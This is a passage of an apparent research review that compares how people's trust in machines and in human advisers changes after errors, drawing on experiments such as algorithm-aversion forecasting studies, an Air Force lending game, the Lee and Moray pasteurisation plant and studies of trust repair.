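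In a second study, Georganta and Ulfert's *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), participants did work together. The final sample had 247 pairs of students, each with a designer and a software developer, who planned a fitness app by text message. In some pairs, the developer was presented as an AI but played by a student, so the technology's limitations would not affect the results. After the task, designers who thought they had worked with an AI gave it lower scores for cognitive trust (3.95 against 4.25), while affective trust hardly differed. The pattern for Dawn was the opposite, with the AI scoring lower on affective trust and about the same on cognitive trust.

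Developers who played the AI gave their designers lower scores for cognitive trust than other developers did (3.92 against 4.17), even though all the designers were human. That gap is almost as large as the one in the designers' ratings. Playing a machine may have made these students feel more distant from their partners, or the designers may have treated them more coldly. Either way, at least some of the loss of trust came from how the partners got along rather than from beliefs about a machine's abilities.

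*Would you trust an AI team member?* reports no such difference between three-member teams with and without AI. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* describes a related study in which a human or an AI joined small groups that were brainstorming. Groups with the AI felt less united, and people identified less with the AI than with their human teammates, but they felt just as safe speaking up. People can accept an adviser's figures without feeling this kind of bond, so measures of team spirit are poor evidence about who will follow whose advice.

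Initial trust also depends on the machine's form. In a 2020 review of research on trust in AI, Glikson and Woolley found that trust in robots tends to start low and grow as people interact with them, while trust in software, whether it has a virtual character or works unseen inside another product, tends to start high and then fall. An experiment in Delft likewise found that people initially trusted a robot teammate less than a human one. The standard account's claim that trust in machines starts high therefore fits software at best. Robots are closer to its description of people, who have to earn trust by performing well.

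### Novices and experts

In most of the comparisons that favor machines, the human adviser has no special skill. The human aid in the detection task was another student, and most of Logg's human advisers were ordinary participants.

In 1997, Lerch and colleagues found that people trusted an expert system more than human novices but not more than human experts. In a later experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people similarly trusted a human expert most, then an AI, then a novice. The machine's lead disappeared when the human was an expert, which suggests that people did not trust it more simply because it was a machine.

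Studies with doctors as the human advisers had similar results. In an experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006), cited by Logg and colleagues, participants imagined that they were patients and followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In another study, identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human expert.

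Logg and colleagues object that comparisons with a doctor are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much weight one expert's opinion deserves. People who follow the doctor may be prejudiced against computers, or they may correctly believe that the doctor knows more. Logg's team showed the effect of the label more clearly by holding the quality of the advice constant. But their participants couldn't tell that the "algorithm" and the "other participants" were equally accurate, so they may have made a sensible guess about which was more likely to be right.

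Hou and Jung proposed in 2021 that perceived expertise explains much of the conflict between studies of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. People tend to accept a machine's advice in studies that portray it as highly competent and reject it in studies that portray it as less competent than people. A direct test would reverse the usual roles by comparing advice from an untested program written by a beginner with advice from a recognised specialist. If people still preferred the program, they would be showing a preference for machines as such.

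Comparisons with a human specialist can also fail because of how researchers measure trust. For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map of past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity pointed to one route, while a human intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video.

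Students who saw the situation as riskier trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was no different. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that working out whether to trust the map may have been too much extra effort for students who were already working hard. But the researchers asked students to rate risk and workload rather than varying them, so a nervous student might have seen more danger and also found it comforting to listen to a person.

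The study can't show which source the students trusted more, because it used one questionnaire for the officer and a different one for the map. The analysis covered the students' ratings but not the routes they chose. In an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes that did measure reliance, the 40 participants relied more on automation when the risk was higher. The two results may not conflict, since people can feel more trust in an officer and still take the route with the fewest bomb sites.

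The pharmacist's colleague is a licensed professional, so this situation is closer to the comparisons of machines with experts than to those with students. There is therefore no good reason to assume that the pharmacist initially trusts the software more than the colleague. This also weakens the perfect automation schema as an explanation for the loss of trust after the software displays 660 milligrams. If the pharmacist expected just as much of a qualified colleague, the schema doesn't explain why the colleague's mistake would reduce trust less.

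## Experiments comparing a machine's error with a person's

Some experiments found that a machine loses more trust than a person after the same error, as the standard account predicts. Others found no difference, and a few found that the person loses more. Forecasting tasks provide the clearest support for the account, while experiments with expert advisers and human teammates provide the clearest evidence against it.

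To test the claim, a researcher could divide pharmacists into four groups. Two groups get their doses from software and two from a colleague, and in each pair only one group sees the 660-milligram mistake. Suppose that trust in the software averages 85 without the mistake and 70 with it, while trust in the colleague averages 80 without it and 75 with it. Then:

extra loss for the machine = (85 − 70) − (80 − 75) = 10

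Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the error depends on who made it. The 15-point drop for the software isn't enough to show an interaction, because trust in the colleague might have fallen just as much.

Interactions are also hard to detect. This one combines the chance variation in four averages, so its margin of error is twice as wide as the margin for the average effect of the error in the same experiment. A small study that finds "no difference" between a machine and a person may have had too few participants to detect one.

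### Errors by machines alone

Some of the evidence that people lose trust in machines after an error comes from experiments in which only a machine made errors. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

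Distrusting a reliable aid is poor calibration, but without a human aid for comparison, we can't tell whether the students would have judged a person more fairly. The effect of the explanation is more informative. A pharmacist who knows that the software misreads pounds can predict when it will fail, and so has less reason to doubt the rest of what it displays. However, the explanation also made students trust and rely on the aid more when this wasn't warranted, so it may have reassured them without helping them catch errors.

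Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson showed in 2006 that the kind of mistake a machine makes affects how much people trust it. Their participants searched for targets with an aid that missed either easy targets or difficult ones. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that misses obvious targets must be bad at finding harder ones. People could reason the same way about a colleague, but this experiment didn't include one.

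Studies of trust after a machine's error often cite the comparison with people rather than test it. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* repeats the claim that trust falls more steeply after a machine's failure than after a person's. In its experiment, 54 people worked with a robot to move boxes out of a virtual house. For half of the participants, the robot failed at its job in the second game. The failure lowered their trust in the robot and made them like it less, but nobody worked with a human partner.

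### Experiments in which the machine lost more

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a human forecaster. In their experiments, people used applications to predict how well business students had done, or ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw how far off the forecasts were. Everyone then chose whether a bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

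People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Watching the human make larger errors reduced their confidence in the human much less. The standard account predicts this pattern, which led people to choose the worse forecaster.

Participants in these experiments watched a series of imperfect forecasts, so the results don't show how people react to a single mistake. Nobody can predict a student's success exactly, so anyone who expected the model to do so would have had to revise that expectation a lot after watching it. The human forecaster was usually the participant, who already knew from years of experience that they made mistakes. But the researchers found the same aversion to the model when the human forecaster was another participant, so self-regard can't be the whole explanation.

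Prahl and Van Swol tested this more directly in 2017, with human and automated advisers on a forecasting task. Participants didn't use the human's advice more than the machine's in general, but after bad advice they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human. This is probably the best evidence for the claim, because the larger drop doesn't seem to have come from participants relying much more on the machine at the start.

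*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), the final report of a US Air Force project, describes another supporting experiment, by de Visser and colleagues (2016). People guessed the next number in a pattern, with suggestions from a computer, an animated character or a human. At first they trusted the computer most and followed its suggestions most often. As the advisers became less reliable, trust in the computer fell fastest.

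Trust in the computer started higher, so some of its extra loss may not reflect harsher judgement. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues write in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* that de Visser's two follow-up experiments also gave less clear results. The effect of making an adviser more humanlike depended on whether the researchers looked at what people said or what they did.

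### An experienced colleague

Researchers in Berlin ran three online experiments, each with about 300 people. Each participant made ten decisions with recommendations from an AI, an older kind of decision support system or an experienced colleague. The experiments are especially relevant to pharmacists because their colleagues are experts too. The researchers described the AI as an innovative technology based on neural networks and the older system as a fixed algorithm. They told all participants that their adviser was more than 90% reliable.

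For half the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong. In the loan experiment, the adviser recommended a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt. In the X-ray experiment, it reported that 8% of an image was suspiciously bright when the true figure was 59%. The last experiment used the same percentages, but participants judged containers of a reactive mineral at a chemical plant.

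After the ten decisions, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100. These averages include people who saw the error and people who didn't:

| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Fixed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical containers | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

People trusted the colleague most in every task, even estimating the proportion of coloured dots in a picture, which a computer can calculate exactly. The error lowered trust in the X-ray and container experiments, but the researchers didn't find in any of the three experiments that it lowered trust in the machines more than trust in the colleague.

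These results are strong evidence that people trust an expert more than a machine, but weaker evidence that they forgive both equally. In the loan experiment, the error lowered trust by only about 4 points on average. The difference between the AI's loss and the colleague's has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, calculated from the published statistics. The experiment would therefore probably have missed an extra loss of 5 points for the AI.

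Participants also rated their trust only once, after the adviser had given three more correct recommendations. By then, trust could have largely recovered from a sharp fall. Suppose a participant held the all-or-none belief described earlier, with a sound machine right 99% of the time and a broken one right 50%. After six correct answers, an error and three more correct answers, they should expect the machine to be right about 98% of the time, compared with 99% if it had made no error. These experiments are therefore good evidence against a lasting collapse of trust but can't rule out a brief one.

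The researchers also removed between 19 and 32 people from each experiment for accepting the obviously wrong recommendation, because they couldn't tell overtrust from inattention. The precaution was reasonable but may have removed some of the most trusting participants, and only from the groups that saw an error. The average drop in trust after an error may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Participants in the loan experiment trusted the human colleague more, but when they imagined being the applicant, they were more willing to be judged by the AI (3.68 on a seven-point scale) or the fixed algorithm (3.93) than by the human (2.79). The researchers suggest that people want an experienced partner when they make a decision, but an impartial judge when someone decides about them. This is a plausible guess, and a reason to ask what people are trusting an adviser to do.

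In a 2024 experiment with simulated X-rays, Rieger and colleagues compared an AI with a human expert and a human novice. To address the problem of timing, they gave each participant a period of perfect support, then one with failures, then another of perfect support. Trust fell and then recovered. People forgave all three advisers to a similar extent, although they should be especially forgiving of a novice if they expect beginners to make mistakes.

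This pattern is called the "imperfect automation schema". In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define it as trust in an AI that falls and recovers in the same way as trust in a human expert but stays lower throughout. This is the opposite of the standard account's first claim, at least for experts, and it contradicts the third.

Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, found a similar result for unfairness. Some participants saw a preselection of candidates that was mostly male and so might have been biased. Their reactions didn't depend on whether the support came from a person, a machine or a combination of the two, although they trusted fully automated decisions less in general.

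### A teammate who gives the wrong instructions

Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, measured trust before and after a mistake made face to face. Forty people in Delft built figures out of coloured blocks by following spoken instructions from either a humanoid robot or a human teammate. The robot and the human followed the same script, and the human paused before answering questions because the robot needed time to process them.

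In the second of three rounds, the instructions led to the wrong figure, and the teammate then admitted the mistake. Participants rated their trust after each round. Overall trust in the human fell from 5.94 to 4.63, while trust in the robot fell from 4.75 to 4.42. Trust in the human fell about four times as much but remained slightly higher than trust in the robot.

The overall score is the average of three parts, which behaved very differently:

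| Part of trust | Human, before and after | Robot, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.32 to 4.31 | 6.19 to 4.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 to 5.22 | 3.36 to 4.54 |
| Willingness to rely | 6.10 to 4.35 | 4.71 to 4.34 |

Participants considered the human and the robot about equally competent before the mistake, and their opinion of both fell by about 2 points after it. Machines and people rarely start with equal ratings in such experiments, so this comparison is unusually fair. However, each group had only 20 people, so the difference between the two drops is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way.

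Nearly half of the human's extra loss in overall trust came from benevolence, because people thought the robot was much kinder after it made a mistake. The robot may have seemed more considerate than people expected because it admitted the mistake, whereas they would expect a decent person to do so. Guo measured the effect of an error together with an admission, so a machine that didn't admit its error might have lost more trust.

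Most of the rest came from people's willingness to rely on their teammate, which ended at almost exactly the same level for the human and the machine. The human had started ahead and lost that lead after the mistake, whereas in the standard account this happens to the machine.

The setting may have favoured the human teammate at the start. Guo recruited participants through friends and acquaintances, and Guo's sister and friends took turns as the teammate. Guo chose teammates from outside each participant's circle, but participants may still have been more at ease with someone else Guo had invited than with a robot.

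### Poor play, selfishness and broken promises

A bad outcome can mean that someone is incompetent, or that they are selfish or dishonest. The Air Force project separated these possibilities with a game played for real money. The participant, as "banker", lent money to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then sent back some of the proceeds. The runner was supposedly either another person or a small humanoid robot, but the researchers had recorded all the runner's moves beforehand.

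The runner behaved well at first and then let the banker down in the third and fourth rounds, in one of three ways:

- In an ability violation, the runner played badly, bumping into buildings and wandering off to places without boxes.
- In a benevolence violation, the runner collected mainly red boxes, whose proceeds it couldn't share with the banker.
- In an integrity violation, the runner played as well as before but sent back less than it had promised.

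The banker got back only half of the loan in each case, so any difference in trust had to come from the apparent reason for the loss.

The project's earliest comparison, *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021), gave no such reason; the runner simply returned less than expected. Trust fell by similar amounts for the human and the robot, whether the researchers measured opinions of the runner, intentions to trust it or the size of the loans.

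In the project's in-person test of all three violations, the robot lost more perceived trustworthiness than the human after an ability violation, as the standard account predicts. But it also lost more after a benevolence violation, which a belief that machines are flawless doesn't explain, since the robot was playing well. There was no difference after an integrity violation.

In an online version of the experiment, by contrast, the human lost more perceived trustworthiness overall than the robot did. Alarcon reports in the summary that the robots suffered the greater declines, but this is true only of the in-person study. The two studies also used different analyses, so the setting may not be the only reason their results conflict.

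Loans in the in-person study, however, fell about equally for both partners after a violation. If people had really come to think the robot was the worse risk, they would probably have lent it less.

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues describe a version with 44 participants, who may be part of the same in-person sample. The fall in perceived trustworthiness didn't depend on whether the partner was a robot or a human, but after a violation people lent the robot more than the human. The researchers call the study underpowered. It had about seven people for each combination of the three types of violation and two partners.

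The comparison was also uneven because the robot sat on the participant's desk, moving and talking, while the human partner went to another room after a brief introduction. It's hard to know how participants interpreted a robot that kept money for itself. Some may have thought it incapable of greed, and others may have been confused.

The later *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) found that perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity all differed between human and robot partners, but again found no difference in behaviour. The Air Force work therefore suggests that people may describe a robot's failures differently from a person's without acting on the difference.

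### An obvious error by a fellow student

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, looked at what people do immediately after an error. Students watched pairs of short videos from vehicles searching an office building and reported whether each showed a terrorist, a bomb, an unconscious civilian or an empty room. Two advisers made recommendations, and participants believed the advisers were either robots or students who had done the task before.

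Ross expected participants to be more forgiving of the student advisers than of the robots. After an adviser made an error, Ross measured how often participants agreed with its next recommendation, which was always correct. Participants agreed with the students less often than with the robots after obvious and moderately obvious errors, and about equally often after subtle ones.

Participants probably didn't notice many of the subtle errors, so these trials are a rough baseline. If participants simply disliked advice from students, they should have agreed with students less often than with the machine after subtle errors too. They did so only after obvious errors, the opposite of the interaction the standard account predicts.

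The effect was small. The type of adviser explained about 5% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the adviser after an error, while the obviousness of the error explained about 52%. Participants' ratings at the end of the session showed no difference between their trust in people and their trust in robots. Because of a programming fault, Ross could analyse only the advisers that were right 75% of the time. People might react differently to an error by an adviser that is rarely wrong.

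Ross also found that participants agreed with the next recommendation 80% of the time after a false alarm and 95% of the time after a missed target. Ross attributes the gap to how clear the errors were. If so, counting an adviser's errors won't predict how much trust it loses, because some errors are much easier to spot.

### The results side by side

The table shows how differently researchers have tested the same claim.

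| Study | The person | Task | Error | When the researchers measured trust or reliance | Who lost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | The participant or another participant | Forecasting | Ordinary inaccuracy | After participants had watched many forecasts | Machine |
| Prahl and Van Swol | A human adviser | Forecasting | Bad advice | During a series of forecasts | Machine |
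| De Visser and colleagues | A human adviser | Number patterns | Falling reliability | As reliability fell | Machine |
| Berlin experiments | An experienced colleague | Loans, X-rays, containers | One obvious error | Once, after three more correct answers | No difference found |
| Rieger and colleagues | An expert or a novice | X-rays | A period with failures | Across periods with and without failures | No difference found |
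| Alarcon and colleagues | A supposed second player | Lending game | Unexplained low repayment | Over several rounds | No difference found |
| Alarcon, in person | A supposed second player | Lending game | Poor play, selfishness or a broken promise | Over several rounds | Robot, except after a broken promise |
| Alarcon, online | A supposed second player | Lending game | The same three | Over several rounds | Person overall |
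| Guo | A teammate in the room | Building with blocks | Wrong instructions, then an admission | After every round | Person |
| Ross | A fellow student | Searching videos | Obvious to subtle errors | At the next recommendation | Person, unless the error was subtle |

The studies vary greatly in size, several come from the same laboratory, and the errors range from a slightly inaccurate forecast to a missed terrorist, so counting the rows would be a poor way to settle the matter. But if people generally forgave a person more readily than a machine, the opposite results with a fellow student, with a teammate and in an online game would be surprising.

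### Why the results disagree

The person's expertise explains quite well whether the machine or the person starts with more trust, since people trusted machines more when the alternative was a novice in the experiments on initial trust. But expertise doesn't seem to explain which one loses more trust after an error. Rieger's team found no difference in forgiveness between the machine and the person, whether the person was an expert or a novice. In Ross's experiment, the human advisers lost more trust than the machine even though they were ordinary students.

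A better explanation for some of the results is that whoever is trusted more at the start has more trust to lose. De Visser's computer began with the most trust and lost it fastest. Guo's human teammate began with more trust than the robot and lost more, while the two teammates' competence scores started almost level and fell by about the same amount. This would also explain how careful researchers could get opposite results without making a mistake.

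The Berlin results neither support nor contradict this explanation. The statistics imply that the error in the X-ray experiment lowered trust by about 6 points on average. If participants had lost the same percentage of their trust in the colleague and in the AI, trust in the colleague would have fallen by only a point or two more, too small a difference to detect with so few people. Prahl and Van Swol's result is harder to explain this way, because their participants didn't generally prefer either adviser's advice but still turned away from the machine more.

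Forecasting may be a special case, because Dietvorst's participants thought that a human forecaster was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a formula will keep making the same slight errors while a person might improve, it would be reasonable to hold an error against the formula for longer, although choosing a worse forecaster in the hope that they will improve is still risky.

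The Berlin experiments partly test this idea, because the AI supposedly used learned parameters and the older system a fixed algorithm. If the ability to learn protects an adviser from losing trust, the AI should have lost less trust than the older system after an error, but the researchers found no such advantage. However, they never told participants that the AI would learn from the mistake it had just made, so the idea could still be right.

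An obvious error could reduce trust in a machine more or less than trust in a person, and there are good arguments for both outcomes. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* suggested that a machine may seem alien and unpredictable if it misses something plain to any human. But an obvious error is stronger evidence about a person's general ability than about a machine's. Someone who misses a terrorist in plain view was probably not paying attention and will miss the harder cases too. A machine may fail on an image that people find easy and succeed on one that they find hard, because it doesn't process images as people do.

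Anyone who understood this would lose more trust in the person than in the machine, as Ross's participants did. The students in that experiment had also supposedly done the task before, so participants may have assumed that a mistake on an easy video was careless.

Little direct evidence shows that all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is broken, causes trust to fall more steeply after a machine's error than after a person's. In the Air Force's online study, participants who scored high on this belief came to see the robot as less benevolent after a violation. But if people think this way, an error should mainly lower their opinion of the machine's ability. According to a later passage in Alarcon's report, the belief also predicted changes in perceived ability, though the main account of the results mentions only benevolence.

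People's ideas about motives may matter more when the failure looks deliberate. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues found hints of this in a small sample. People thought the robot had less integrity than the human after poor play, but more after a broken promise. The researchers suggest that a robot can't really betray anyone because it has no intentions. This evidence is tentative, because the pattern fell just short of statistical significance and the larger studies found no difference between partners after a broken promise.

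The results also depend on whether researchers measure trust by asking people about it or by observing their behavior. Ross found a difference in reliance but not in trust ratings, while the in-person Air Force study found a difference in ratings but not in lending.

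## Studies of how trust changes over time and can be repaired

Two people can give the same trust rating even though their trust has changed in different ways. Suppose two pharmacists both rate the dosing software at 75 out of 100 on Friday. One pharmacist's rating fell from 90 to 50 after an error on Monday and has risen since, while the other's has fallen a few points every day. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by asking for ratings repeatedly. Studies that do this find that trust in a machine falls faster than it rises but often recovers at least partly. There is little evidence that it recovers more slowly than trust in a person.

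### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known early experiments of this kind in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants in the first experiment completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after the faults.

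The damage didn't all come at once. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray described this with an equation in which trust depends partly on its own previous level. In simplified form:

trust now = *a* × trust after the last trial + *b* × the plant's output − *c* × fault

The last term applies only on trials with a fault. Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and that a fault takes 20 points off trust on a 100-point scale. If the pump then works normally, trust will be 16 points below its usual level after one trial, 13 after two, and 10 after three. In this model, trust recovers through good performance alone, quickly at first and then more slowly.

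The real operators' trust did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See suggest that this was partly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller work.

Operators changed their trust ratings much more readily than they switched from manual to automatic control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators took over manually when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, and the others continued manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure. They weren't avoiding extra effort, because switching on the automation took no more keystrokes than controlling the plant manually.

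Trust alone therefore doesn't predict well whether operators will use automatic or manual control. Lee's model, which also included operators' confidence in their own manual skill and their general leaning towards or against automation, accounted for between 61% and 86% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. An operator who loses some trust but still thinks the machine controls the plant better than they do has no reason to take over. They may watch it more closely, though, because Lee found that people checked automation more often when they trusted it less, and a log of who controlled the plant wouldn't show this change.

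### Forty ratings from each person

The plant experiments had few faults. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* tested whether trust still falls faster than it rises when errors are common. First, 75 adults looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Then, in each of 40 trials, they picked which of two pictures they had seen. After they chose, an image-recognition aid suggested one of the two, and they could change their answer. They learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

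Two combinations of answers almost never occurred. Trust changed as follows in the other six:

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A fair comparison of failures with successes has to keep everything the same except the aid's advice. When people were wrong both before and after the advice, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6, a ratio of about 2.6. When they were right both times, bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2, a ratio of about 3.1.

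A loss of 4 or 5 points out of 100 is far smaller than the collapse that the standard account describes. But these participants had already heard that the aid would make mistakes, and the averages combine the loss after the first error with the losses after all later ones. The researchers also excluded extreme values, which may have removed a few of the steepest falls in trust.

The final result affected how much trust people lost. When people were right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer but only 3.7 if they kept the right one. The researchers call this outcome bias, because the aid had made the same mistake either way. Similarly, a pharmacist who catches the 660 milligrams just in time should lose less trust than one who learns of it after the child has had the dose. However, *Trust in automation Part II* (1996) found that in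 another simulated plant, any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on how the system performed.

People also compared the aid with themselves. Good advice raised trust more when they had been wrong on their own (1.9 points) than when they had already been right (1.2). Bad advice seemed to lower trust more when they had been right (5.0) than when they had been wrong too (4.2), but that difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, experts will be slow to trust a good machine, because they will usually have the right answer already, so good advice will raise their trust less and bad advice will lower it more.

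### Whether the imbalance is a bias

It may seem unfair to subtract three points for an error and add only one for a correct answer. However, the model of trust as an expected success rate predicts something similar. If someone expects an aid to be right with probability *m*, their loss after an error is proportional to *m* and their gain after a correct answer to 1 − *m*, so:

loss ÷ gain = *m* / (1 − *m*)

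Someone who expects the aid to be right 75% of the time should therefore lose three times as much trust after an error as they gain after a success. The participants' trust changed in roughly this ratio, so the imbalance alone isn't evidence of prejudice against machines. But they didn't follow the model exactly. Under the model, the ratio should be about 2.3 for an aid that people expect to be right 70% of the time and 9 for one they expect to be right 90%, but the aid's actual reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed after each trial.

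Trust can reach sensible levels even if each error always lowers it three times as much as a correct answer raises it. With that penalty, trust should drift down if the aid is right less than 75% of the time and up if it is right more often. After the last trial, people rated their trust at 57 for the 70% accurate aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. They trusted the more accurate aids more, though these ratings aren't estimates of accuracy.

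*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a lower ratio of about 1.5 and attributes it to a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, *Evolving Trust in Robots*. The abstract of that meta-analysis describes which factors predict trust in robots and contains no such ratio. The results that Kalluri lists from it are correlations, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it, and these can't show whether one failure changes trust more than one success. Kalluri also gives two different figures for the number of studies in the meta-analysis, 69 and 142. The ratio of 1.5 is therefore a poor benchmark. The ratios of 2.6 and 3.1 come from measured changes, though only on one task.

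Whether trust rises or falls over time depends on how often an aid errs as well as on this ratio. If an aid is right nine times out of ten, and each error lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, trust still rises overall. In Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams, the simulated people lost more trust from a failure than they gained from a success, yet their total losses were only 0.07 to 0.55 times their total gains. Kalluri chose the simulation's rules, so it illustrates the arithmetic but can't show how real people behave.

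### Early and late errors

The timing of a system's errors can affect how much people trust it, even when the number of errors is the same. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, had people operate a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. The system made its errors in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout. People trusted it less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent, which suggests that trust can recover after early errors. Older adults adapted to the kind of errors the system made, as younger adults did, but took longer.

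An online experiment published in 2024 suggests the opposite. Its 98 participants judged whether blue or orange squares filled more of an image, with the split always 51 to 49. They saw a recommendation from an automated aid on each of 300 trials and rated their trust in it after every ten. For one group, the aid was right 50% of the time at first and improved in steps until it was always right. For the other group, it was always right at first and declined to 50%.

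Trust in the declining aid fell, but only after a delay, so for a while people trusted it more than they should have. Trust in the improving aid also fell, and it didn't recover even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes. The researchers then tested a third group, whose aid started at 70% reliability and reached 100% by the fourth of six stages. This group's trust rose as the aid improved and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that people should start using a machine only once it is reliable enough, perhaps about 70%.

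The memory of early errors doesn't fully explain these results. Suppose someone remembers every trial equally well and starts out expecting a 75% success rate, with that expectation counting as much as 20 observations. After 50 trials with an aid that is right half the time, their estimate falls to 57%. It then rises at every stage and is back at 75% by the end. Remembering the bad start would slow the recovery of trust, but it wouldn't make trust keep falling while the aid improved.

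A more likely explanation is that participants couldn't see the improvement. The researchers never told them whether they or the aid had been right, and the images were very hard to judge. In Sanchez's simulator, by contrast, people saw the results of their actions immediately. In the 2024 experiment, trust also followed the aid's reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own judgement, which fits this explanation because they may have felt better able to spot the aid's mistakes.

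The group with the improving aid also became more accurate as the aid did, although they said they trusted it less, so they must have followed its advice at least some of the time. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings would wrongly conclude that they had stopped using it.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

After an error, a machine or its makers can also try to restore trust with words. An apology expresses regret and may accept blame, an explanation gives a cause, and a promise commits the machine to doing better. If the pharmacy's software displays only an apology for the 660 milligrams, the pharmacist learns nothing about the next dose. If the message explains that the software read pounds as kilograms, the pharmacist knows which doses to check. A promise that the error won't happen again is reliable only if somebody has fixed the software.

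Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with a robot co-worker that repeatedly made mistakes. According to Kalluri, none of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. Denials worked worst. In related work, apologies were more effective with people who thought the robot could feel emotions, and explanations were more effective with people who thought it had intentions.

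Kalluri describes the first result as a "three strikes" limit on repair. A robot that has failed and apologised three times is probably less reliable than it first seemed, so someone whose trust returned to its starting level would be ignoring good evidence. The experiment also did not include a human co-worker who failed and apologised as often, and people might have lost patience with a person just as quickly.

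De Visser and colleagues' 2016 experiments with number patterns included a human adviser as well as a computer, and trust in the computer fell fastest. When the advisers also made humanlike attempts to repair trust, the differences in trust largely disappeared. The computer's steeper loss of trust therefore seems to have depended partly on how it behaved after giving bad advice, which designers can change.

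Good performance after an error can also repair trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Han and Ko in which obvious errors by an AI adviser sharply reduced trust, and later corrections partly restored it.

### An AI that catches a person's mistake

In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether an AI can protect trust in a human expert by catching the expert's mistakes. In an online simulation, 157 people played students planning their courses with an academic adviser. For about half of them, the plan included a course that broke the rules, and the adviser missed it at first. The adviser then found the problem by checking a rule book, by asking an AI to check, or through an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. All the participants ended up with a valid schedule.

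Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again on a seven-point scale:

| Kind of checking | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI that the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI that checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The adviser's mistake clearly reduced trust, but the researchers found no statistically reliable evidence that either kind of AI check limited the loss. The averages do suggest some protection. The largest and smallest differences in the table are 1.36 points apart, with a margin of error of about 1.2 calculated from the published figures. That gap would count as reliable if it were the only comparison, but it is the most striking of many possible ones, and the overall test across the three kinds of checking showed no reliable difference. A moderate benefit remains possible,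 and a larger experiment could settle the question.

People trusted the AI about as much when it caught the mistake as when there was no mistake to catch, perhaps because they saw the catch as a routine check and had never seen the AI fail. Kim and colleagues conclude that people continued to hold the human adviser responsible. That is plausible, but the study measured trust and did not ask participants whom they blamed.

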